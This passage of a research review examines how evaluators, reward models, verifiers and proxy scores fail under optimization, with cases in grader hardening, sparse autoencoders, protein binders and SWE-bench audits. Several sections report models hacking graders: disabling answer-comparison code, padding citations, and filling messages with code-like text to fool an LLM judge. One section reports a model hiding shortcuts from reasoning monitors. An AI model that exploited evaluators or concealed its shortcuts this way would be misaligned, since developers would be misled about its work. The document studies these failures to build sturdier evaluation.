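The sandbox alone stopped most known exploits, because many depended on tampering with the grader. It did little against informed attackers. The repairs then lowered these attackers' success rate by almost ten percentage points a round at first, but by only 0.8 points a round over the last five rounds. Even if that pace held, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds.

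The gates protected valid work much better than the single solver had. Without the gates, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed, although informed attacks also succeeded less often (57.5%). Letting the hacker see the code mattered even more. When Luna had to attack without seeing it, the final success rate of Opus 5's informed attacks was 91.2%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and making one repair against all of them. With the same gates, informed attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the full loop. One task shows why repetition helped. The hacker disabled the function that compared answers, the fixer supplied a different one, and the hacker disabled that too. The hacker could not have attacked the second function before the first repair added it. Opus 5 beat the single-repair grader in all three attempts, but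 failed in all three against the loop's grader.

On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's attacks all failed when it could not read the hardened grader, but 81.1% succeeded when it could. The zeros in the earlier study may likewise have depended on what information the attackers had. The new study also counted an attack only if another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed that it was cheating, so the table omits any exploit that Sol misclassified as legitimate.

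### Retraining a reward model

A learned reward model has no faulty line of code to edit, so the usual repair is to retrain it on new labels. Developers have long done this in rounds while training language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies how far this retraining reduces over-optimization.

In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer. A small reward model learned from those choices, and the language model then trained against it. From the second round on, the new labels covered the kind of answer that the previous reward model had encouraged, including any it had overrated.

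Over-optimization tended to shrink with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model's preferences. For most variants, gold score gains had slowed markedly after three rounds. Every variant still showed a small amount of over-optimization after the fourth round.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, which used only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size. A reward model trained only on the latest labels can presumably lose what it learned about older exploits. Having more labels probably doesn't fully explain the advantage, because if the √(log *M*) rule that Aouad and colleagues found applied exactly, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons of the same kind would raise the achievable gain by only about 10%.

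The language model's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was reliable, though it lost the progress of earlier rounds. Models that carried over their previous training often failed to recover from early over-optimization. A program search has a similar problem after its evaluator is repaired. Unless the search rescores its database, old exploits keep their high scores and continue to serve as parents.

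The conditions favoured the loop because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the result. Human labellers make mistakes, and retraining on their labels would pass those mistakes on to the reward model.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Attacking an evaluator through training takes a lot of compute. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* whether a test that needs little compute can show beforehand which evaluators will fail. They chose the task of explaining access rules because a program could compute the truth.

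Each rule set allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing features, and its true score was high if it cited the ones that mattered and no others. The researchers trained it against seven types of flawed verifier, while the exact verifier scored every answer without influencing the training.

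Before the model's training, each verifier scored texts whose true quality was known. The *selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. A verifier is *optimistic* if it scores texts too high on average and *pessimistic* if it scores them too low. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from different random seeds.

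| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| No relevant feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Decision is right, reasons ignored | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 5% random noise in reading citations | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% random noise | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random noise | 0.308 | 0.641 |
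| Similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The second and third verifiers failed in the same way. Neither penalized irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. The "enough" verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667.

The verifier that ignored reasons instead gave full marks to nearly every answer, because nearly every answer had the right decision. This left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Noise weakened the training signal without encouraging any particular trick. An out-of-date verifier with one rule missing did no clear harm. Its scores were often far too low, but it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training depended mainly on the ranking.

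Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the results as

damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*.

Damage is how far the model's final true score falls below that of a model trained on the exact reward. The selection error, *s*, is measured on the training tasks, and *u* is the share of training steps that provide any signal, which a short pilot run can estimate. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same selection error did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was optimistic.

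That comparison measures harm per unit of misleading signal, not total harm. Training with 15% noise ended at about the same true score as training with the optimistic verifier in the table's third row. The noise affected every step, while the optimistic verifier gave no signal in half the steps. Pessimism alone therefore does not make a verifier safe.

The researchers had fitted the formula after the first runs, so its real test was the replications, which used a second software implementation and varied the model, numerical precision and other settings. The "enough" verifier did damage in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain why. Optimistic verifiers were again more harmful per unit of error, by a factor of 3.2, though the interval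 ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit can therefore help choose which verifier to repair first, but it can't yet predict how much harm an unrepaired one will do.

One planned comparison suggests that the answer also depends on the model being trained. When one model received better preparation, the damage from the "enough" verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A flaw that a weak model barely exploits may become serious when a better model trains against the same verifier.

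### A judge repaired with one check

The audit relied on texts of known quality. When a task has no exact check, testers can sometimes create examples of known quality by changing a correct solution in ways that clearly keep it correct or make it wrong. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for its benchmark, in which agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone. The benchmark's verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses an LLM to judge free text.

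When the researchers used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent found a flaw that such tests had little chance of revealing. It filled its messages with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. The messages contained no useful answer, but they confused the judge into accepting them. The researchers added a general check on message style, and in later training runs the exploit stopped and no new one appeared.

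They also compared the verifier with human verdicts on 450 recorded attempts. It agreed on 98%, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. The figures were 72% and 53% for an LLM given all the criteria in one prompt. The recorded attempts came from agents running the benchmark, not from agents trained against the verifier, so this comparison shows only that the verifier is accurate on ordinary attempts. The evidence that it withstands optimization comes only from the later training runs.

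### Penalizing the evidence

Gaia2's style check became part of the score the agent was trained to raise. That can backfire, because a search can avoid such a penalty by hiding the exploit instead of giving it up.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports the second outcome at Google, after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize a model's written reasoning.

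Adding a check to the score works better when the exploit can't succeed without failing the check. A program can't keep the whole cache and stay within a correctly enforced limit on cache size. Gaia2's exploit probably needed the strange text to confuse the judge, so the agent couldn't hide the text and still succeed. But a model can take a shortcut without writing about it, so penalizing the writing doesn't reduce what the model gains from the shortcut.

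Developers can instead keep such a detector out of the score, use it to find exploits, and then repair the evaluator so that it no longer rewards them. The detector should stay informative for longer, because fooling it does not directly raise the score.

### When the loop converges

The loop can produce a reliable evaluator only if good and bad candidates differ in a way the evaluator can detect. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires an agent to overwrite a file securely. Ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result in the test environment, so no change to the grader's code would let it distinguish the two. Repairs must also block exploits faster than they create new ones, and exploits that were already blocked must stay blocked.

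Even when these conditions hold, progress usually slows because the attacker finds the easy exploits first. Suppose that in each round an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of ten easy exploits in an evaluator, and a 0.1% chance of finding each of a hundred obscure ones. If every repair works, about 98 of the obscure exploits will remain after 15 rounds, but the attacker will have only about a 15% chance of finding any exploit in the next round. A stronger attacker with a 2% chance of finding each obscure exploit would have nearly a 90% chance.

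Something like this happened on KernelBench. In one version of the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the hacker could not read the grader and the fixers did not share repairs. The loop classified the grader as robust after two rounds, but Claude Opus 4.7's attacks then succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any repairs. In the full version, the hacker was still finding exploits after 14 rounds, although the outside attacks had all failed since round eight. The success of the loop's own hacker was therefore a poor guide to how well the grader would resist other attackers.

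Failed attacks do provide some statistical evidence. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attacker's chance of success per attempt is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Across the benchmarks in the later study, Opus 5 had at first been able to exploit 295 tasks without reading the grader. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. For any one of those tasks, three failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

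A large search makes far more attempts than that, so testers would need an enormous number of trials, as they do to confirm any very low false acceptance rate. They may need fewer here, because an attacker trying to cheat should succeed more often than an ordinary candidate. But the limit applies only to attackers with the same abilities, information and methods as the one that failed.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this matters less when the hacker and the model under test come from the same generation, because they will tend to find the same exploits. That is plausible for a benchmark, where the model under test does not change, but in training the model keeps learning from the evaluator's scores. Wang and colleagues warn that it can learn a general habit of treating the evaluator as separate from the task, and carry that habit over to new evaluators. If the hacker stays the same, it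 will gradually become a worse stand-in for the model, so developers would have to keep attacking the evaluator with newer versions of the model during training.

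## Trying the winner in use: sparse autoencoders and protein binders

Attacks on an evaluator reveal its flaws, but it takes downstream tests to establish that its top-ranked candidates are useful. Researchers in two fields have run enough of these tests to compare the results with the scores that guided the search. One field develops sparse autoencoders, tools for examining the inside of language models, and the other designs proteins that bind to a chosen target.

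### Two scores for a sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which people can't easily read. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to break each list down into recognizable concepts. Its encoder converts the activations *x* into a much longer list *h*. Most entries in this list, called *latents*, are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few latents that are active:

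h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices *W* and the vectors *b*. In the basic design, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most latents to zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one concept.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses, so researchers have mostly judged SAEs by two proxies. *Sparsity* is the average number of active latents per token, written L₀, and lower is sparser. *Reconstruction* measures how much the rebuilt activations preserve. One version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, include among their metrics, is

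(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the language model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the original ones. If these errors are 2.0, 2.5 and 7.0, the score is 0.9.

An SAE can do well on both proxies without finding useful concepts. With unlimited latents, it could assign a separate one to every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with one active latent at a time but explain nothing. A more realistic problem is *feature absorption*. An SAE with one latent for "mammal" and one for "pig" activates both when the text mentions a pig. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it activates only one, which improves sparsity. In the same way, a latent for words starting with S can respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

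Another weakness of L₀, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team point out, is that it depends only on how often latents fire on average. One latent that fires on every token adds as much to L₀ as a hundred that each fire on 1% of tokens. Their SAEs contained latents that fired very often and had no clear meaning. The team added a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency, which removed most of these latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

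### Eight metrics instead of two

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Some metrics are diagnostic. In one, an LLM describes a latent after seeing text that activates it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Other metrics are closer to practical use. One swaps latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Another takes a classifier that has learned to rely on gender to predict a person's profession, switches off the latents most related to gender, and measures whether the predictions improve.

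Better scores on the two usual proxies did not reliably bring better results on the other metrics. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns concepts at several levels of detail at once, is the clearest example. At low L₀ it ranked fifth of the seven designs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but it was the best design on five of the eight metrics in the range of sparsity people typically use. A search that kept only the leaders on that trade-off would have discarded it.

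Adding a third score might not have helped. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, both reconstruction and the LLM's interpretability score generally improved. But absorption got worse in every design (only slightly in Matryoshka), and most designs became worse at removing the reliance on gender. A search that averaged reconstruction and interpretability would have favored larger SAEs and missed both problems.

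Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging SAEBench's eight metrics into one score, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and any choice of weights would hide trade-offs. That is reasonable for a person choosing an SAE for a particular job. But an automated search such as the one by Chen and colleagues needs some rule for ranking candidates, so its designers have to decide how to combine its metrics.

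The wider set of metrics also has limits. Most of the practical metrics need labelled concepts, so they cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Matryoshka's advantage at removing unwanted correlations appeared in a model with 2 billion parameters but not in one with 160 million. On several of the tasks, methods that don't use an SAE did better than any SAE, which a ranking of only SAEs would not show.

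### Comparing SAEs with simpler tools

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made that comparison for probes, the small classifiers that read a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing grammatical sentences or front-page headlines. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations and others on a small set of SAE latents. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need less data and be less affected by wrong labels.

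In most of the experiments, the researchers imitated someone choosing a tool in practice. They picked the probe with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without them. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favored SAEs through luck alone.

With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve results on average when data was scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. With wrong labels, which make validation scores unreliable, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary probe in a direct comparison. Overall, SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets.

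How useful the SAE probes looked depended heavily on the strength of the alternatives. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that read a whole prompt instead of only its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried such probes on 60 datasets, the probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes a good way to read whole prompts too, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. A downstream test can therefore make a method look useful only because little work went into the method it was compared with.

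Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released since 2023. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they conclude that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks, and tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.999 on the new datasets. Single SAE latents did much worse. Probes using about 20 latents did well on unseen prompts similar to the training data but less well on the new datasets, where the team had expected SAEs to have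 an advantage.

One of their measurements helps explain why reconstruction was such a poor guide. The team trained an ordinary probe on activations that an SAE had reconstructed. On familiar prompts, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations, but on the new data it was 0.048 lower, so the SAE had lost information that mattered mainly on the new data.

After this project and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority but did not abandon SAEs. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

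### The case for SAEs

People who still see promise in SAEs can reply that these tests used them badly or tested the wrong thing. *CE-Bench* (2025) cites Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who argue that SAEs steer a model's behavior well if users select the right latents. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and others in which modified SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related data, though the ordinary probes read only one token.

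Probing may also be an unfair test, because it starts from a concept that someone has already labelled, whereas people often want SAEs to reveal things nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues made such a discovery. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests in their data responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, but could repeat them by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

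They accept that probing is itself a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only a little. Smith and colleagues likewise became less sure that an ideal SAE should have won their test. Failure on one task is therefore fairly weak evidence, as is Wen and colleagues' single trial of one method on a production model. The lack of clear wins across many tasks is stronger evidence because, as Smith and colleagues argue, convincing uses for a major advance should not be so hard to find.

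Work in 2026 has not reversed this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but this result doesn't depend on choosing a suitable downstream task. Researchers have also begun to question the measurements, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). For now, the best-supported use of SAEs is exploring models and data. There is little evidence that they beat simpler tools on tasks that are already defined.

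### Control scores in molecule design

Drug designers have a more definite question to answer, which is whether a molecule has the intended effect. Laboratory tests are too slow to run on every candidate in a large search, so programs often guide the search with a model that predicts the answer.

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) showed early on how this can go wrong. The researchers split a set of molecules with known activity in half and trained a classifier on the first half. They used its predicted probability that a molecule is active as the search score. They also trained a separate control classifier on each half. During the search, the search score kept rising, but both control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell.

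The first control is trained on the same data as the search classifier, so a gap between the two comes from quirks of the individual trained model. The second control also reveals quirks of the particular half of the data. Neither can detect errors from how chemists collected the whole dataset, since all three classifiers would share them.

*Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021) attributes the problem to the classifiers instead of the search. *Reinterpreting Goal-Directed Generation Failures as QSAR Model Issues* explains that nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed before the search began. If they already disagree about high-scoring molecules in the original data, the control scores will lag behind the optimized score even when the search behaves normally.

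This is a fair objection to blaming the search algorithm, but it doesn't make the search score more trustworthy. Picking molecules with high scores selects for the classifier's errors whether those molecules are old or new. The advice from Renz and colleagues to stop when the control scores stop rising still makes sense, though it requires setting aside data for the controls, and that data is hard to spare when only a few molecules have known activity.

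### Designing with one predictor and filtering with another

A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a receptor. Older methods generated huge libraries of designs and filtered them by estimated physical energy. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, these methods generally had success rates below 1%, or even below 0.01%, depending on the target.

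Newer methods rely on *structure predictors*, neural networks that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. BindCraft, a widely used design program, searches directly for sequences that one of these networks scores well. As *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes, it starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold2-multimer to predict how the resulting protein and the target would fit together. AlphaFold2-multimer also outputs a confidence score for its prediction. BindCraft calculates how changes to the sequence would affect that score, adjusts the sequence to raise it, and repeats. The full program also uses ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given shape, and Rosetta, which estimates physical energies.

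A search like this can find a protein that binds, or one that only scores well on the predictor. Running the same predictor again can't distinguish them, because both already score highly on it. A filter needs to make different mistakes from the predictor used in the search. A second predictor with a different design or training should give low scores to some of the sequences that exploit the first. This protection is incomplete because most predictors are trained on the same public collection of protein structures.

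Low agreement between two predictors can mean that at least one of them is inaccurate, so it is not a good sign in itself. If two scores have unrelated errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the truth. A correlation of only 0.09 would then mean that at least one predictor has a correlation with the truth of no more than 0.3. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports biases and limited agreement among predictors used as filters.

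Even so, laboratory results have been much better than before. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates of 10–100%, depending on the target. Tamarind Bio's vendor guide, *Bindcraft*, lists the number of targets as 12. These rates cover only the designs that laboratories tested, after the program had discarded many others.

An independent group then used BindCraft, without adjusting it, to design short peptides instead of the larger proteins it was built for. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5, but no detectable binding for the peptides aimed at PD-1/PD-L1, an immune-system interaction.

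### How well the scores predict binding

In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) collected 3,766 laboratory-tested designs against 15 targets. They ran several structure predictors on each design and extracted more than 200 features. They then measured how well each feature ranked binders above non-binders.

Their measure was *average precision*. For each real binder in a ranked list, it takes the share of designs up to and including that binder that are binders, then averages those shares. If the binders in a list of four come first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75. Ordering a long list at random gives an average precision of roughly the overall share of binders.

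The best single scores focused on the region where the two proteins meet. One, AlphaFold3's ipSAE, had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE, a commonly used older score. Adding physical measurements, such as binding energy per unit of area and how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) later tested newer predictors on 3,532 of these designs, 391 of which (11%) were binders. The table shows average precision, calculated separately for each target and then averaged over 13 targets. Each combined score is the average of the predictors' ipSAE scores after they are put on a common scale for each target.

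| Score | Average precision |
|---|---:|
| AlphaFold3 | 0.55 |
| ESMFold2 | 0.61 |
| ESMFold2-Fast | 0.62 |
| Mean of ESMFold2, ESMFold2-Fast and Protenix v2 | 0.66 |
| Agreement between predicted and designed position | 0.45 |
| Mean of the three, with agreement at one-quarter weight | 0.65 |

Combining three predictors raised the average precision by only 0.04 over the best one alone (interval 0.02 to 0.07). A gain this small is about what one would expect if the three amount to far fewer than three independent evaluators, and two of them are versions of the same model. The fourth kind of score added nothing, perhaps because it came from the same predictions, whereas the physical measurements that helped Overath and colleagues came from a different kind of calculation. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* similarly finds that features of the sequence alone carry information about success that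 structural scores do not capture.

### Results after a search

Those figures describe old designs from many projects. Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, also reports a test in which a search optimized against the three combined predictors. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed binders for 16 targets. They chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs, improved the most promising candidates and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two laboratories then tested the designs. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

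The highest-ranked designs still bound most often. In the main campaigns, 49% of first-ranked designs bound, compared with 39% of the top ten and 28% of all 30. More computation may also have helped. On the same 13 targets, Mythos Preview's success rate was 26.7% when it worked on all targets at once and 36.7% when each target had its own campaign and 2.8 times the computing budget. The greater focus on each target could also explain the increase. Either way, the campaigns show no sign of the decline that occurred under hard optimization against reward models.

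The predictors did become less informative about which of the delivered designs were best. The three that had guided the search had an average precision of 0.52 on these designs, against 0.31 for a random order. Seven predictors that had not been part of the ranking score reached 0.57. The search could explain this gap, because the agents had already discarded designs with low scores from the first three, which left less difference between the remaining scores. But seven predictors may also do better than three for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

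The more serious failures were targets to which almost no designs bound. None of 90 designs bound to maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, and only three of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial one. The median scores for these two targets were between 0.68 and 0.70. The designs for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, had a median of 0.72, and 54 of 90 bound. The combined score was useful for picking better designs for most targets but was a poor predictor of whether a target would fail altogether. Testing a few designs for each target in the laboratory would have shown the difference.

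*Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) reports that binders were easier to separate from non-binders when the score left out the predictor's confidence in the loops that recognize the target. These loops matter most for binding but are hard to predict, so including them can add more noise than information. Combining confidence with the predicted coordinates did not always improve on confidence alone.

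### How often each test can run

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to take at most one to two hours per SAE. At that speed, a hundred processors could run it at least 1,200 times a day, so a search could easily use it as its score. The eight metrics would then be under the same optimization pressure as sparsity and reconstruction. Downstream tests of SAEs have already started to move in this direction. Farrell and colleagues ran their unlearning experiment to test whether SAEs could remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and it is now one of SAEBench's metrics. A developer whose SAE does badly on one task can also argue for a different task, because researchers have not agreed on what an SAE must be good for.

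Protein designers have less freedom to choose a favorable test, because a design either binds to the target or it doesn't. They also usually get far fewer attempts. Even in a fast project, getting a laboratory result for a design takes nearly two weeks. The Claude campaigns had computing budgets of $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for 14, about $330 or $120 for each design sent to the laboratories, before the cost of making and testing it. *BoltzGen* reports strong binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets after testing at most 15 designs for each. With so few tests available, designers search using the predictors and test only the finalists in the laboratory.

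Laboratory measurements can also be wrong. The two laboratories in the Claude study agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs they both measured. If both were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, each would be wrong about 6% of the time. Some of the disagreement had other causes, since the laboratories attached the proteins differently and in one case used different forms of the target. The researchers also had to reject signals that looked like binding but came from a change of solution or also appeared with an unrelated protein.

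A winner's measured strength can also be partly luck. The winning entry in an open competition to bind the protein RBX1 had a dissociation constant of 26 nanomolar, where lower means tighter binding. Shanehsazzadeh had it made and measured again, and the result was 45 nanomolar. Claude's best design measured 3.9 on the same plate, but 7.0 after the researchers reanalyzed the first laboratory's measurement and included the second laboratory's. Both designs still bind, so luck affects their ranking more than the conclusion that they work.

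These errors will matter more as laboratory tests get cheaper. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports screening more than a million candidate binders against 133 targets. At that scale, even a low false acceptance rate would mean accepting many non-binders. If designers used the results to guide new designs, the laboratory test would become a search score, and the search could favor proteins that produce a signal without binding their targets.

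Binding is also only a proxy for medical use. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition to design binders that make engineered immune cells respond to CD20, a protein on certain blood cells. The organizers tested the designs in those immune cells, where a binder also has to trigger the right response. Of 12,000 designs, 707 (about 6%) succeeded, and teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The organizers then identified features that would have nearly doubled the success rate if used as a filter, but they found them in the same results, so the filter still needs a test on new designs.

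## Human spot checks of work that passed automatic tests

Protein designers can test their final candidates in a laboratory. For software and research, the nearest equivalent is often an expert who reads the work and decides whether it is good enough. The best evidence on what such spot checks find comes from software, where most code has automatic tests and large projects have *maintainers* who decide which changes to accept.

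### Patches that pass the tests

In a small comparison reported in *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of runs, the model's code passed all of the original developers' tests for the task, which were hidden from the model. METR's staff then examined 15 of the model's *patches*, or proposed code changes, and judged that none was ready to merge.

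Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of those four lacked the main function the task asked for, and none included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one mergeable. The failure of all four in review is weak evidence, since it would happen one time in 16 even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with project maintainers. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent receives a description and the old code, and its patch must pass hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. METR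 did not tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

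Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus produced many more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional patches for poor code quality. Whether those patches count as false acceptances depends on the goal. The tests were not designed to measure style, so someone who only wants working code would find them more reliable than these figures suggest.

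METR's adjustment is generous to the models in one respect. Suppose that a share *g* of the AI patches deserve merging, and that maintainers accept 68% of the deserving patches and a share *f* of the others. If they accept a share *a* overall, then

g = (a − f) / (0.68 − f).

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that *f*, the rate at which maintainers accept undeserving patches, is zero. If *f* is 10%, an acceptance rate of 34% means that only 41% of patches deserve merging, not 50%. The 68% is also based on just 47 patches, so the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

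The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. However, nobody had searched against the tests, and generating patches until one passed would probably let through a larger share of bad ones, as in the resampling experiments by Stroebl and colleagues.

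### Checking the tests themselves

Experts can also examine the evaluator instead of the candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

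The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so valid solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

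These flaws mostly cause tests to reject good patches, while METR's maintainers mostly found bad patches that the tests had accepted. The findings differ partly because an audit of often-failed problems will find many tests that are too strict, whereas METR examined passing patches, where the errors of lenient tests appear. An audit has to sample both passes and failures to find both kinds of error.

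The 59.4% therefore applies to only part of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of all 500 if the others were sound. That is still higher than the 5–10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The audit also showed that a pass can reflect memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

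It later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, classifying 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If the engineers were right, the agents missed many cases of lenient tests, the flaw that matters most in a search because a search can exploit it.

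Repairing a test does more than reviewing a single patch, because it makes the verdict on every later candidate more reliable. But OpenAI's reviewers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody checked the other 445 in this way. Checking a random sample of those would have shown how many broken tasks the filter could have missed.

### How much a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of the candidates that passed the automatic tests are bad, a random sample of *m* contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*m*, the same as for a series of failed attacks.

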